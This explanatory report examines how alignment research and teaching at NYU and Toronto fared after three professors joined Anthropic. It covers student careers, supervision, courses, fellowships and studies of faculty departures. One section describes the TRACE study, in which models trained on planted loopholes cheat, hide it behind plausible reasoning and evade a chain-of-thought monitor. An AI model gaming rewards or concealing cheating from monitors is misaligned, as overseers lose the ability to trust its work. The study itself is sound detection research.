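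Bettencourt has stayed closer to Duvenaud's earlier research. He writes in *Jesse Bettencourt* that Duvenaud and Grosse jointly supervised his master's degree and that he began a doctorate under Duvenaud in 2019. He co-authored the neural ODE paper that made the lab famous, and he still works mostly on differential equations and generative models. In 2025 he spent a year as an intern at NVIDIA, where he led a project to reduce noise in the training signals of some image-generation methods. The result can be used in data attribution, Grosse's subject, though the project was mainly about generating three-dimensional objects from text.

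Two of Bettencourt's co-authors at NVIDIA appear to be James Lucas and Jonathan Lorraine, who had written papers with Grosse and Duvenaud respectively. If so, some people from the Toronto labs went to NVIDIA and did not work on alignment there, though Grosse and Duvenaud had turned to it.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates, records only two students for Duvenaud, Chris Cremer in 2020 and Grathwohl in 2021. The list is certainly incomplete. Bettencourt's co-authors include Lorraine, who published with Duvenaud from 2017 to 2023, and Dami Choi, who did so from 2018 to 2024, much as doctoral students would. Neither Duvenaud's CV nor his home page identifies which co-authors were students, so Lorraine and Choi are not in the table.

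### What the count can show

He He's other trainees are a useful comparison because their next jobs are better documented. Excluding visiting students, nine people besides Feng finished a doctorate, postdoc or master's degree with He He between 2021 and 2024. Some may have changed jobs since.

Yanda Chen finished a doctorate in 2024 and joined Anthropic. The same year, Richard Yuanzhe Pang went to Meta and Trieu Trinh went to Google DeepMind. Two postdocs became assistant professors, Abulhair Saparov at Purdue University and Chen Zhao at NYU Shanghai. One of four master's students, Xiang Pan, began a doctorate at NYU, and the other three went to Google, the start-up Verneek and the streaming service HBO Max.

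| Destination | Thirteen people in the first table | He He's nine other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier company, including Meta | 1 | 3 |
| Other company, or a general engineering job at Google | 0 | 3 |
| Government institute | 0 | 0 |
| Non-profit | 0 | 0 |
| University faculty | 1 | 2 |
| Still studying | 2 | 1 |
| Not confirmed | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the thirteen have no confirmed destination, too many to calculate a reliable percentage from the first column. Of the eleven who were no longer students, one certainly went to a frontier company and up to nine others may have done the same, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

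The gaps probably make faculty jobs look more common than they are. Universities list their professors, so a former postdoc who joins a faculty is easy to find. Companies rarely list their researchers, and former students often stop updating their personal pages. Anyone who left research altogether would be hardest to find.

The zeros for government institutes and non-profits are especially uncertain. The NYU group trained people to test models and design oversight experiments, which are skills that government AI safety institutes and organisations such as METR look for. But staff at these organisations often sign reports as a team and may have no public profile, so the zeros mean only that none of the confirmed jobs was of this kind.

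Most of the NYU names come from published studies, so people who spent a year in the group and published nothing are missing. They are less likely than first authors on well-known papers to have gone to a leading lab or a faculty, so the list probably overstates the share who did.

A clearer pattern appears among the people who finished with He He, including those she co-advised. All three doctoral graduates went to companies that build large models, and all three postdocs became assistant professors. Six people are too few to establish a rule, and the jobs may reflect what they already wanted, since researchers who take a postdoc have usually decided to try for a university career. Even so, the pattern suggests that postdoc posts, which Bowman and Grosse stopped offering, matter most to a university that wants its alignment researchers to become professors.

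### Supervision with the professor away

#### Sharing students at NYU

Bowman kept advising research at NYU after he left for Anthropic, but he relied on colleagues for much of the everyday supervision. Pfau's only official adviser, for example, was He He, so his position at NYU did not depend on when or whether Bowman returned.

Advisers there already often shared students. Of the six doctoral students and postdocs who finished with He He in 2023 and 2024, four had at least one other adviser. Pang and Zhao also worked with Kyunghyun Cho, Chen with Kathleen McKeown and Zhou Yu, and Feng with Bowman. Bowman could therefore use the same arrangement for his own students instead of finding emergency supervisors.

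Senior researchers such as Michael could also guide newer members' experiments day to day. This may have worked well for people who already knew what they wanted to study. But a research scientist on a temporary contract cannot normally admit a doctoral student or promise to stay until the thesis is finished.

On an advice page at NYU, Bowman wrote that he was not recruiting students, visitors or staff for the 2023–24 or 2024–25 academic years. He suggested that applicants try the group's other faculty and senior researchers. Any doctoral students who joined in those two years probably came through other professors.

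A pause in admissions takes time to reduce a lab's output. If a professor admits one student a year and each stays for five years, the lab has five students. After two years without admissions it still has three, and they are the most experienced, so its output may hardly fall. After five years it has none, and it needs another five years of admissions to return to its old size. Bowman's leave no longer has an end date, so the pause has probably lasted well beyond the two years he announced.

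Other professors can fill the gap if they have the time and money. NYU Courant names He He and Mengye Ren as leaders of the group alongside Bowman, and both can admit students to it. Both are assistant professors, and most academics at that rank are still building the research record they need for tenure. The arrangement therefore moved work from a tenured professor to colleagues who probably had less job security.

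Bowman's advice page also describes how he separated his two jobs. He would not advise Anthropic applicants before their interviews, and generally did not answer questions about the company sent to his NYU address. He could refer someone for a job only after working directly with them for several months. This rule is a sensible guard against favours to strangers, but his NYU students, unlike most other applicants, could meet it through their ordinary research.

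#### Working beside the supervisor in Toronto

Grosse solved the problem of distance for Bae and Anil by having them work beside him at Anthropic on the influence-function study.

Students in this arrangement depend on one person for both their degree and their standing at a company they may later join. They may find it harder to change subject or to criticise the company when their supervisor works there. Neither Bae nor Anil is known to have complained of this. Anil's later papers at Anthropic cover subjects well beyond Grosse's specialism, so he at least does not seem to have been confined to it.

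Grosse has also kept recruiting students at the university. On *Graduate Students*, his University of Toronto page for applicants, he wrote that he was taking new graduate students but no postdocs, whom he directed to the Vector Institute. Students had to apply through the computer science department, which held interviews in January, and he had no time to answer individual enquiries beforehand. The page was still up in September 2025, so his job at Anthropic had not closed the lab to new students.

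Grosse does not say why he accepts students but not postdocs, even though students usually need more of a supervisor's time. One reason may be that postdocs cost more. Another may be that researchers with doctorates who want to work with him on alignment can apply to Anthropic.

Grosse also supervises undergraduates, mostly from Toronto's computer science and engineering science programmes, and several have been first authors of papers at leading conferences. Anil and Bao both came through engineering science and had co-authored papers with Grosse by 2019, before they became his doctoral students. If undergraduates keep joining, the university can keep training alignment researchers even when its graduates go to companies. Grosse noted that he did not have time to supervise everyone who was qualified, which was probably true of most machine learning professors, whether or not they had a second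 job.

#### Duvenaud's sixteen months away

Duvenaud's absence was short enough that his students could wait for him or continue with his help from a distance. Bettencourt had been a doctoral student for about four years when Duvenaud joined Anthropic in 2023, and was still one when Duvenaud returned. The absence covered only about a fifth of Bettencourt's seven years of doctoral study, so it cannot be the main reason his studies took so long.

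From mid-2023 to the end of 2024, Duvenaud's CV lists four papers with Anthropic colleagues and four with researchers outside the company. These last four cover how an inspector could verify what data a model was trained on, using language models to make numerical predictions, teaching a model to measure its own uncertainty, and a problem in quantum chemistry. They show that his university research continued, though some of the projects must have begun before he left, and co-authorship reveals little about how often he met a student.

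By July 2026 Duvenaud was again inviting people to join his group, with instructions for prospective members on his home page. The lab will probably be different for new students, because he now describes his research as AI governance, evaluation and reducing catastrophic risks, and his work on probabilistic models as past work.

#### The students' own accounts

Anil, Bao, Bettencourt and Pfau have all written short descriptions of their research and named their supervisors. None of them says what it was like to have a supervisor at a company, but they still identify themselves with their professors. Bettencourt, for example, introduces himself as Duvenaud's student, and Anil names Grosse and Hinton before describing his work at Anthropic.

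Such pages are weak evidence that supervision went well, because students use them to find jobs, and someone who hopes for a good reference is unlikely to complain about a supervisor in public. The people best placed to describe any problems may be those who changed supervisor or left without a degree, and none of them appears in the table.

### Who trains students now

Feng is the clearest example of someone who learned alignment research with Bowman and can now train doctoral students at another university. He worked on how models recognise and favour their own writing, one of the NYU group's central subjects. If his first students arrived in autumn 2024 and take five or six years, they will finish in 2029 or 2030. The benefit to universities from Bowman's brief period as an alignment professor will therefore keep growing long after he stopped running the group.

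Saparov and Zhao can also supervise students, but He He deserves more credit for them than Bowman does, and they may not focus on alignment. Pan stayed at NYU for a doctorate and could become a professor later. Bettencourt has already passed on some of what he learned by teaching two machine learning courses at Toronto, though not specifically about alignment.

Anil and others at Anthropic can train colleagues and interns, but they cannot award degrees. Some company researchers also teach outsiders through fellowships, as Bowman does at MATS. Such training can be excellent and much quicker than a doctorate, but a student who wants to spend several years on a question no company has asked still needs a professor with a place to offer. Of the people in the first table, only Feng is known to have become a professor.

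## What the universities published and taught after the moves, 2024–2026

Nobody appears to have counted the alignment papers NYU and Toronto have produced each year since 2021, with and without Bowman, Grosse or Duvenaud as authors. Such a count would be the most direct measure of how much alignment research the universities kept, but the result would depend heavily on the definition of an alignment paper.

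### Counting papers

The Jinesis AI Lab, which Zhijing Jin set up at the University of Toronto in December 2024, shows how much a count of alignment papers depends on the definition of alignment. By early 2026 the lab claimed 60 peer-reviewed papers and 39 preprints, and its newsletter listed ten recent ones. Two of the ten are about whether models' safeguards hold. One tests how models respond to requests for help with propaganda or surveillance, and the other studies how fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. The other eight cover subjects such as political bias, historical revisionism and causal reasoning. Counting all the lab's papers would credit Toronto with 99 alignment papers in little over a year, while counting only those about safeguards would give perhaps 20, if the ten are typical. Neither Grosse nor Duvenaud is an author of any of the ten.

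A paper usually appears about a year after the work starts, so papers from 2023 often reflect decisions that a PI made before leaving. The field also grew quickly, so a university's paper count could rise while its share of the field's output fell. If its output doubled while the field's grew fivefold, it would have lost more than half of its share.

The table covers every paper dated 2021 or later in the list of selected papers on Duvenaud's home page, classified by hand. It leaves out his newspaper articles. A paper counts as safety work if it is mainly about making AI systems safe, checking how they behave, or keeping people in control of them.

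| Year | Papers listed | Safety work | Safety work that used Anthropic's staff or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The change of subject is clear, but the seventeen papers are weak evidence of the author's total output because he chose them himself. Papers are dated by publication, so the one on sycophancy counts for 2024 although he and his co-authors finished it in 2023. Some of the classifications are debatable, including the decisions to count a 2026 paper on how AI systems understand their own identity and to leave out a 2024 method for teaching a model to measure its own uncertainty.

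Four of the seven safety papers relied on Anthropic, including one from after his return. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Duvenaud and three co-authors examined 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude to see whether the assistant was weakening people's independence, for instance by drafting personal messages that users then sent word for word. Fewer than 0.1% of the conversations (under 1,500) carried a severe risk. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly. A professor with no ties to Anthropic would have had difficulty getting the data, so counting papers by affiliation would credit Toronto with one that also depended on the company.

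The same exercise would be even less informative for NYU, since Bowman co-wrote all the group's main studies up to 2024. His NYU colleagues' work since then is more useful evidence.

### What the NYU group is now

The NYU Alignment Research Group still exists as an affiliation for people who work on language models and worry about the long-term effects of very capable systems. It overlaps with three other NYU groups and the linguistics department. When NYU Courant announced Microsoft's $25,000 gift in July 2026, it described the group's research in almost the same words as the group's home page. The writer may therefore have taken the list of leaders from older material too, which would explain why it included Bowman. Microsoft attached no conditions to the money.

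He He and Mengye Ren, the two other leaders in the notice, run their own labs. Ren's Agentic Learning AI Lab, which dates from 2022, develops methods that let AI agents keep learning in the real world. One of its papers from March 2026 uses an idea from research on human vision to help a system plan. Another introduces a test in which a model answers questions about first-person videos recorded by several robots or other embodied agents. The lab's *Adaptive Agents and Foundation Models* lists safety alignment as only one of several possible uses for models that can adapt after release. Ren's students may well learn skills useful for alignment, but his lab does not seem to be continuing Bowman's research on oversight.

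He He's current interests include how people can verify what a language model produces on complicated tasks and how to watch for risky behaviour. She was recently looking for one or two doctoral students and was open to enquiries from postdocs, whereas Bowman has stopped recruiting altogether and Grosse takes no postdocs.

It is unclear whether He He has tenure. MATS's page *He He* lists her as an associate professor, while NYU's July notice lists her as an assistant professor. NYU ought to know her title, but its notice was wrong about Bowman. A promotion at the start of the academic year could also explain the difference. If she has been promoted, the group again has an active leader with a secure post.

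### A way to catch hidden cheating

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of how the oversight research has continued. It introduces TRACE, a method for detecting reward hacking that does not show in a model's chain of thought. Bowman's group had studied this kind of omission in 2023.

The method relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. The researchers cut off the chain of thought at various points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often these early answers earn the reward. They plot this success rate against the proportion of the reasoning completed, and the TRACE score is the area under the curve. A model that could earn the reward from the 10% mark onwards would score about 0.9, while one that needed all of its reasoning would score close to 0.

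To test the method, the researchers needed models that cheat, so they trained openly released Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba on tasks with planted loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the question disguised as an ID number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, either the prompt contained the solution or the checker passed any program that included the word "else".

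The models learned to exploit these loopholes and to hide that they were doing so. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. A model that had been given the answer, 48, wrote a plausible argument ending with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the left side equals 96. A model trained with the faulty checker worked through the same problem, reached 115,200, and gave −115,200 as its final answer.

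The researchers could be sure which answers came from cheating because they had planted the loopholes themselves. When the prompt contained the answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one to see whether the model then failed. When the checker was faulty, they regraded the model's answers with a reliable one.

They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger Qwen model that read each chain of thought and judged whether it showed cheating. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at around 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6. The monitor scored less than 0.1 because the models justified the copied programs convincingly.

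The method can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues grouped the training problems by TRACE score and looked for what the texts in each group had in common. In their experiments, this identified the loopholes the models were using.

These strong results depend on some favorable conditions. The researchers chose the loopholes, and each was much easier than the task. TRACE would probably miss cheating that takes as much effort as an honest solution. An honest model that finds a problem easy may also reach the answer early and appear to be cheating. To allow for this, the researchers flag only answers whose scores exceed the same model's average before training, but this assumes that the model was honest then. TRACE also works only if the model writes out reasoning that can be cut short. In one programming test, the smallest model stopped doing so, and neither TRACE nor the monitor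 could be used. The monitors were openly released models that newer systems have since overtaken, so TRACE's lead over a current monitor could be smaller.

University researchers can do work like this on openly released models without a company's help. Applying TRACE to a company's model would require controlling its answers in the same way and knowing how its training rewarded them, which in practice means working for the developer or with its permission.

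Xinpeng Wang, at LMU Munich, and Nitish Joshi, at NYU, shared first authorship. He He and Rico Angell, also at NYU, jointly advised the project. Bowman was not an author, so the oversight research has continued without him, though Joshi had moved to Google DeepMind by the time the paper came out.

He He's choice of projects suggests that this one paper isn't an exception. Her fellowship projects at MATS concern reward hacking and monitoring models that take many steps to finish a task. Two of the three papers that MATS lists as representative, including the one on TRACE, are about models that exploit flaws in how people or software check their work. The third, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), looks at what happens when people do the checking. The three papers show the subject she wants fellows to work on and are not necessarily her own.

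### Alignment courses at Toronto

Grosse taught a graduate course on AI alignment at Toronto in winter 2024 while also working with Anthropic. He wrote in *About This Course*, his introduction for the students, that as far as he knew it was the fifth time a major university had offered the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four had started in the previous six months.

Grosse spent roughly the first half on idealised models of a powerful AI, such as an agent that always plans perfectly for its goal, or a learner that considers every possible explanation of what it sees. No real system will work exactly like this, but one can often prove how the ideal version would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. The second half covered practical methods for language models, including training on human feedback, interpretability and scalable oversight.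 It also covered social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a difficulty Potts had raised with Bowman a year earlier.

Much of the field's early thinking had appeared in scattered online posts. Where good papers existed, students presented and discussed them. Grosse lectured on the other topics, most of which nobody had taught in such a course before.

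He has not repeated the course, according to the University of Toronto's *Past Courses* page. He taught nine courses in the five academic years to spring 2022, none in 2022–23, and one in each of the next two years, most recently a general course on neural networks in winter 2025. The drop coincides with his work for Anthropic, which probably explains some of it, but holders of research chairs also often teach less, and the page may be missing a recent course.

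The computer science department had no replacement ready for 2026–27. The University of Toronto's *Summer 2026 Timetable*, which the department last updated in June, lists nearly 60 graduate courses for the following autumn and winter. None has alignment or AI safety in its title, and the closest is probably one on the mathematics of algorithmic fairness. Neither Grosse nor Duvenaud is listed as an instructor, though a few courses, including the introduction to machine learning, had no instructor yet. Colin Raffel was to teach the neural networks course that Grosse had taught the year before last. Duvenaud also belongs to the statistics department, which has its own timetable, so he may be teaching there.

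Students at Toronto could still study alignment in autumn 2026, but in the mathematics department. Yevgeny Liokumovich's course, Mathematics for AI Safety, has room for 60 and runs for three hours a week from mid-September to early December at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. Anyone can join by video. The course is free to students at the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars, according to the institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*.

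The course covers the theory of deep learning, attacks on language models, interpretability, games between AI agents, and formal guarantees of safety. One week is on scalable oversight, including debate. Instead of taking an exam, students complete a research project, preferably with a new result, and spend the last two weeks presenting their work. Liokumovich recommends lecture notes from three similar courses, including Grosse's and the one Barak teaches at Harvard, so some of what Grosse taught continues at Toronto under another instructor.

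A course in another department reaches different people. A mathematics student can take it without a machine learning supervisor, but a computer science student who wants experience training large models will get little of it from a course built around theory.

### Who is in Toronto now

Grosse still takes graduate students and Duvenaud has started recruiting again, but Toronto no longer depends on them alone. Jin's lab is by far the largest addition, with over 50 members by early 2026, from undergraduates to doctoral students, some working from other countries. It has raised 8 million Canadian dollars in research grants since 2025, more than twice the total listed on Duvenaud's CV since 2017.

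Philanthropists, governments and, less directly, companies fund the lab. Its main funders include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, which also funded Bowman's group, and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute, which partners with OpenAI's alignment team. In 2026, the lab was one of four recipients of a research award from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, run through CIFAR.

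Some of the lab's work is close to the oversight research in New York. Rohan Subramani, a doctoral student, founded Aether, a group that studies the safety of AI agents and employs several full-time researchers. He and a colleague from Aether have studied how the amount of information a model gets affects how well it monitors another model. This work is part of AI control, a field that looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its operators.

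The lab's size limits how much time a professor can give each member. Meeting with each of 50 people for half an hour a week would take 25 hours, so students and senior members must do much of the supervising. That may work well for research assistants on short projects, but outsiders can't tell whether a doctoral student there gets as much of a professor's time as one in Grosse's group.

Tim Rudner was a faculty fellow at NYU from 2022 to 2025 and then became an assistant professor of statistics at Toronto. The University of Toronto page *Tim G. J. Rudner* lists probabilistic machine learning, Duvenaud's old field, among his interests, and he is a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His appointment gave Toronto someone who works on uncertainty and, to some extent, policy, but it does not make him an alignment supervisor. It also did not increase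 the total number of academics in the field, since he came from another university.

Counting only machine learning staff may understate the importance of Toronto's mathematicians. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Jacob Tsimerman is to be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a US-based organization that aims to quantify the risks of AI. Hemmadi still described him as a University of Toronto professor. It is not yet clear how much of his time he will spend at the university.

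The Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Grosse and Duvenaud hold chairs, lists Jin and Rudner as affiliates. The Vector Institute, which also gives scholarships to master's students, counts all four among its faculty or founding members and lists AI alignment first among Grosse's interests. A researcher interested in alignment can therefore find several possible supervisors in the city even if one of them is away, but students still need a department to admit them and a professor there with time to supervise.

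### Fellowships instead of a degree

He He and all three professors who joined Anthropic also mentor for MATS. Its main programme lasts about three months, far less than a doctorate, and fellows can start without waiting for a university's yearly admissions round.

Grosse's fellows work in Toronto. They try to improve training data attribution or use it to study alignment problems such as emergent misalignment. According to MATS, he has focused projects ready for them to start on, though he lets exceptional applicants follow their own ideas. He expects fellows to spend the first two weeks proposing a project with his guidance and the third planning it in detail. Over the twelve weeks, he meets them by video for half an hour to an hour each week and answers questions by message between meetings.

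MATS lists Bowman's subjects as including red-teaming, deception by AI systems, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. For Duvenaud, it lists forecasting, strategy and the effects of AI on society. His is the only one of the three profiles that lists the university first; the other two appear under Anthropic.

A fellowship can work better than a doctorate for someone who wants to find out quickly whether they like the research, or who has the technical skills but needs a first alignment paper and a reference from a well-known researcher. As a MATS fellow, for example, Feng's co-author Arjun Panickssery led the study of whether models prefer their own writing.

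But fellows need a good deal of prior training. Grosse looks for people with a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics, particularly numerical linear algebra, who can work for weeks without close guidance. He also wants them to have experience training deep learning models and some familiarity with large-scale reinforcement learning. Applicants most often get this training at a university, so the fellowship still depends on university degrees, even though it partly replaces them.

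A twelve-week programme also gives fellows little time to fail. A fellow who spends three weeks choosing a project has used a quarter of the programme, and one whose idea fails in week eight can hardly start again. The NYU group's 2023 debate study took almost a year, and Bae's work on influence functions took at least two. A series of fellows could have done parts of either project, but somebody would still have had to keep it going between them, as Bae and Grosse did in Toronto, and to teach each newcomer what the last one had learned.

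Fellows also do not earn a doctorate through the fellowship, and most universities require one of anyone they appoint to supervise doctoral students. Some fellows already have a doctorate, and others go on to earn one.

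## What studies of faculty departures show, and the arguments for and against the moves

Economists were studying AI professors' moves to companies before Bowman left NYU. Their studies cover hundreds or thousands of people, enough to estimate an average effect, while the seven professors who joined companies to work on safety are too few for that. But most of the moves in these studies happened before 2021, and the studies measure only start-ups, patents and papers.

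### Students' start-ups after professors leave

Gofman and Jin (2022) studied whether students whose universities had lost AI professors later founded fewer AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024.

A study of LinkedIn profiles found 211 tenured and tenure-track AI professors in North America who took a company job or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. The annual number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. The University of Toronto was among the universities that lost the most. Of the 211, 141 left academia completely and 70 kept their university posts. The definition of a departure is broad enough that an assistant professor who took an outside role and kept running his lab, as Duvenaud did in 2016, could count.

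Gofman and Jin then used Crunchbase, a database of companies, to find 504 people who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded an AI start-up. For each university and graduating year, they related the number of founders to the share of AI professors who had left in the previous six years. Without its smaller terms, their result for tenured professors was

ln(1 + E) = a + b − 2.6 D

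where E is the number of that year's graduates who went on to found AI companies, and D is the share of the university's AI professors who left with tenure, averaged over the six years. The term a is the same for every university in a given year, which allows for recent graduates having had less time to start anything. The term b is the same for a given university in every year, which allows for lasting advantages such as being near Silicon Valley.

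The average university in the sample had seven AI professors. If one tenured professor leaves, D is 1/7 ÷ 6, or 0.024, and the model multiplies 1 + E by e^(−2.6 × 0.024), or 0.94. A university that would have produced two founders a year then produces about 1.8, or one fewer every five or six years.

Gofman and Jin estimated that a typical rise in departures reduced the number of founders by about 5%. An earlier version, based on 363 founders, had put the drop at 13%, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which includes a summary of their presentation. The estimate shrank as the data grew, and it may change again. The effect on funding was larger. Start-ups founded by graduates of the affected universities raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less for an average company.

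They thought the most likely cause was that students learned less about AI. The effect was clearest when the departing professors had tenure, worked on deep learning or came from one of the ten best computer science departments. It was significant for founders with a master's degree or doctorate but not for those with only a bachelor's degree. Other information technology start-ups from the same universities showed no such effect, so a general local decline is unlikely to explain it.

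They also found that departures four to six years before graduation had the strongest effect, and took this to mean that the students who lost most had arrived after the professor left. This is convincing for master's students, but doctorates take longer, so many of the doctoral students would already have enrolled when the professor left.

Universities that had recently lost professors did not seem to attract weaker students. Gofman and Jin traced 424 winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships in AI and found no sign that fewer of them chose these universities. The measure is narrow, since most doctoral students never win such a fellowship, but it suggests that good students kept coming and found less expertise there.

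### Papers after researchers leave

Two studies follow the researchers who moved. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched researchers who published AI papers to confidential US employment records. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched authors at 89 computer science conferences to their online career profiles.

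| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 42,000 in AI, in the United States | About 150,000 in computer science, worldwide |
| Move | Lasting move from academia to industry | Move to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft |
| Papers afterwards | 65% fewer a year | 57% fewer after five years, compared with researchers who took tenure-track jobs |
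| Other changes | 530% more patents a year; pay up 63% compared with similar academics who changed universities | 10 percentage points less likely to publish any work that others cite |

Miserocchi and colleagues found a smaller fall in AI papers (46%) than in other computer science papers (65%). They estimated that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year to these moves. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and they noted that researchers who joined the big firms had been publishing more and more before they moved, which complicates the estimate. Some of the later fall was a return to normal if these researchers had been working unusually hard to attract an offer, but the true loss was larger if their output would have kept rising.

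It is less clear whether the papers that movers still write are better or worse. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Their sample covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to the review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms wrote more of the most-cited tenth of AI papers. Both findings could be right if a few movers write very influential papers and the rest write less influential ones than before.

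Companies also came to dominate the other resources that AI research needs. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described this in a 2023 *Science* article, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. In 2004, 21% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry; by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. That year, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. This was the situation just before Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud moved, and it helps to explain their moves.

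### How far the results apply to alignment labs

Gofman and Jin found that students founded fewer companies after AI professors left, and their explanation is that students learn less about a new and difficult subject when the people who know it best leave. The explanation matters more for alignment than the finding does, since few people would regret that an alignment lab's students founded fewer companies. Students' learning should have suffered in the same way when alignment professors left in 2022, because even fewer professors could teach the subject. When an AI professor left, the average university in the study lost a seventh of its AI professors. Bowman was one of two principal investigators when the NYU Alignment Research Group started.

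The delay of four to six years also applies here. Bowman began his leave in 2022, so the affected students would graduate between 2026 and 2028. For Duvenaud the range is 2027 to 2029, though his absence was short enough that the effect may be negligible. A study in 2026 could look for the kind of damage Gofman and Jin found in only the first of the affected students.

Students whose professor leaves now have more substitutes than they did in 2010. They can read the notes from Grosse's alignment course or do a MATS fellowship with a company researcher. Gofman and Jin considered the abundance of free online AI courses and code and still found that departures had an effect, so these substitutes probably make up for only part of the loss.

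The studies of publication are a poorer guide to these moves. Miserocchi and colleagues defined top firms as six large technology companies, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the AI papers in their data were written before large language models, and they compared the movers with people starting tenure-track jobs, which implies that many of the movers were young. Bowman and Duvenaud were established professors when they joined Anthropic, which publishes a good deal of its safety research. Neither man's publication record suggests anything like a 57% drop, though paper counts miss much of Bowman's recent work.

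The studies also handle partial moves badly. Akcigit and colleagues classify people by their best-paid job, so an American professor with Grosse's arrangement would count as having left academia if the company paid more. They also say that their records miss most consulting income. Gofman and Jin count the 70 professors who kept a university post together with the 141 who did not. None of the seven alignment professors appears to have resigned, so a comparison of those two groups would be useful here.

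*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), a study of tenured and tenure-track professors at American research universities, includes two warnings that apply to all this work. Professors who move are not a random sample, and publication counts miss mentoring, teaching and leadership, which are most of what a lab loses when its head leaves.

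### Access, influence and jobs

The most common argument for the moves is that companies have the important models and the computers needed to study them. Thompson told MIT Sloan, in discussing the *Science* article, that one might worry that academics "would get priced out" of deep learning, and that his research showed this was happening. Dragan reportedly joined Google DeepMind for much the same reason. The influence-function study is good evidence for this argument because its main findings depended on Anthropic's models.

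Moving a professor is arguably an inefficient way to provide access, because only the professor and perhaps a few students get it. A shared facility such as Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric provides more limited access to researchers at many universities. Some alignment research doesn't need such access at all, as the NYU debate experiments and the TRACE method for catching hidden cheating show. Access is therefore a strong argument for moving when the research concerns a model's training data or a model before its release, but a weak one for much other research. A shared facility cannot replace access in the strong cases, because companies will not put their unreleased models on it.

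A second argument, which Bowman made in his founding post, is that companies doing dangerous work are worth helping if they want to make it safer. A professor who joins a company can affect a system that millions of people will use, while one outside can only publish findings and hope the company reads them. Bowman's team, for example, could assess Claude Opus 4 before its launch.

Critics of this argument can argue that a wealthy company could have hired someone else if he had not gone, and Anthropic's work on sabotage did continue after Duvenaud left. But replacements were harder to find in 2022, when few people worked on AI safety, than in 2024, so an early arrival probably made more difference than a late one. Influence also depends on the company keeping the professor in the job, and OpenAI moved Madry off its Preparedness team after about a year.

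The third argument is that students benefit, because a professor at a company can show them which problems matter there and help them get jobs working on those problems. Anil, who followed Grosse to Anthropic, is an example. Gofman and Jin similarly suggested that ambitious students might prefer a university whose professors had gone to industry, but found no sign in their fellowship data that such students preferred or avoided these universities.

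Students seem able to get industry jobs without their professor leaving the university. Miserocchi and colleagues tested how much a single publication helps, using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes public both the papers it accepts and those it rejects. They compared about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to rejected authors whose paper ratings and careers resembled those of accepted authors. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Students and postdocs gained the most. A supervisor who stays at the university and helps a student write a good paper therefore also helps that student get into industry, as He He's record at NYU suggests.

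### Supervisors, critics, publication and agendas

The oldest objection to the moves is about teaching. In a 2019 opinion article that Gofman and Jin quote, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia asked who would train the next generation if industry kept hiring the leading scholars. Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in 2017, and added that governments also needed experts and that neither they nor universities could match private salaries. The pay gap has since grown. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in American industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 in academia, both in 2015 dollars.

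Companies and fellowships also train people, often faster than universities do, and in 2022 the field may have needed researchers quickly. But a field that trains people only for companies will eventually run short of teachers. Alignment has not reached that point, since other professors at NYU and Toronto can take students. The objection is strongest for long leaves, which make it hard to appoint a successor.

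Sanders and Schneier (2026) worry more about the loss of independent critics. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, an essay for *Nature*, they called on scientific institutions to favour collaborative structures with a public mission over competing for stars. In the version on Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, titled *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, they warn that the departures threaten curiosity-driven research, independent critique and ethical scrutiny. They cite a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If that is roughly right, universities are losing the people whose criticism would carry the most weight.

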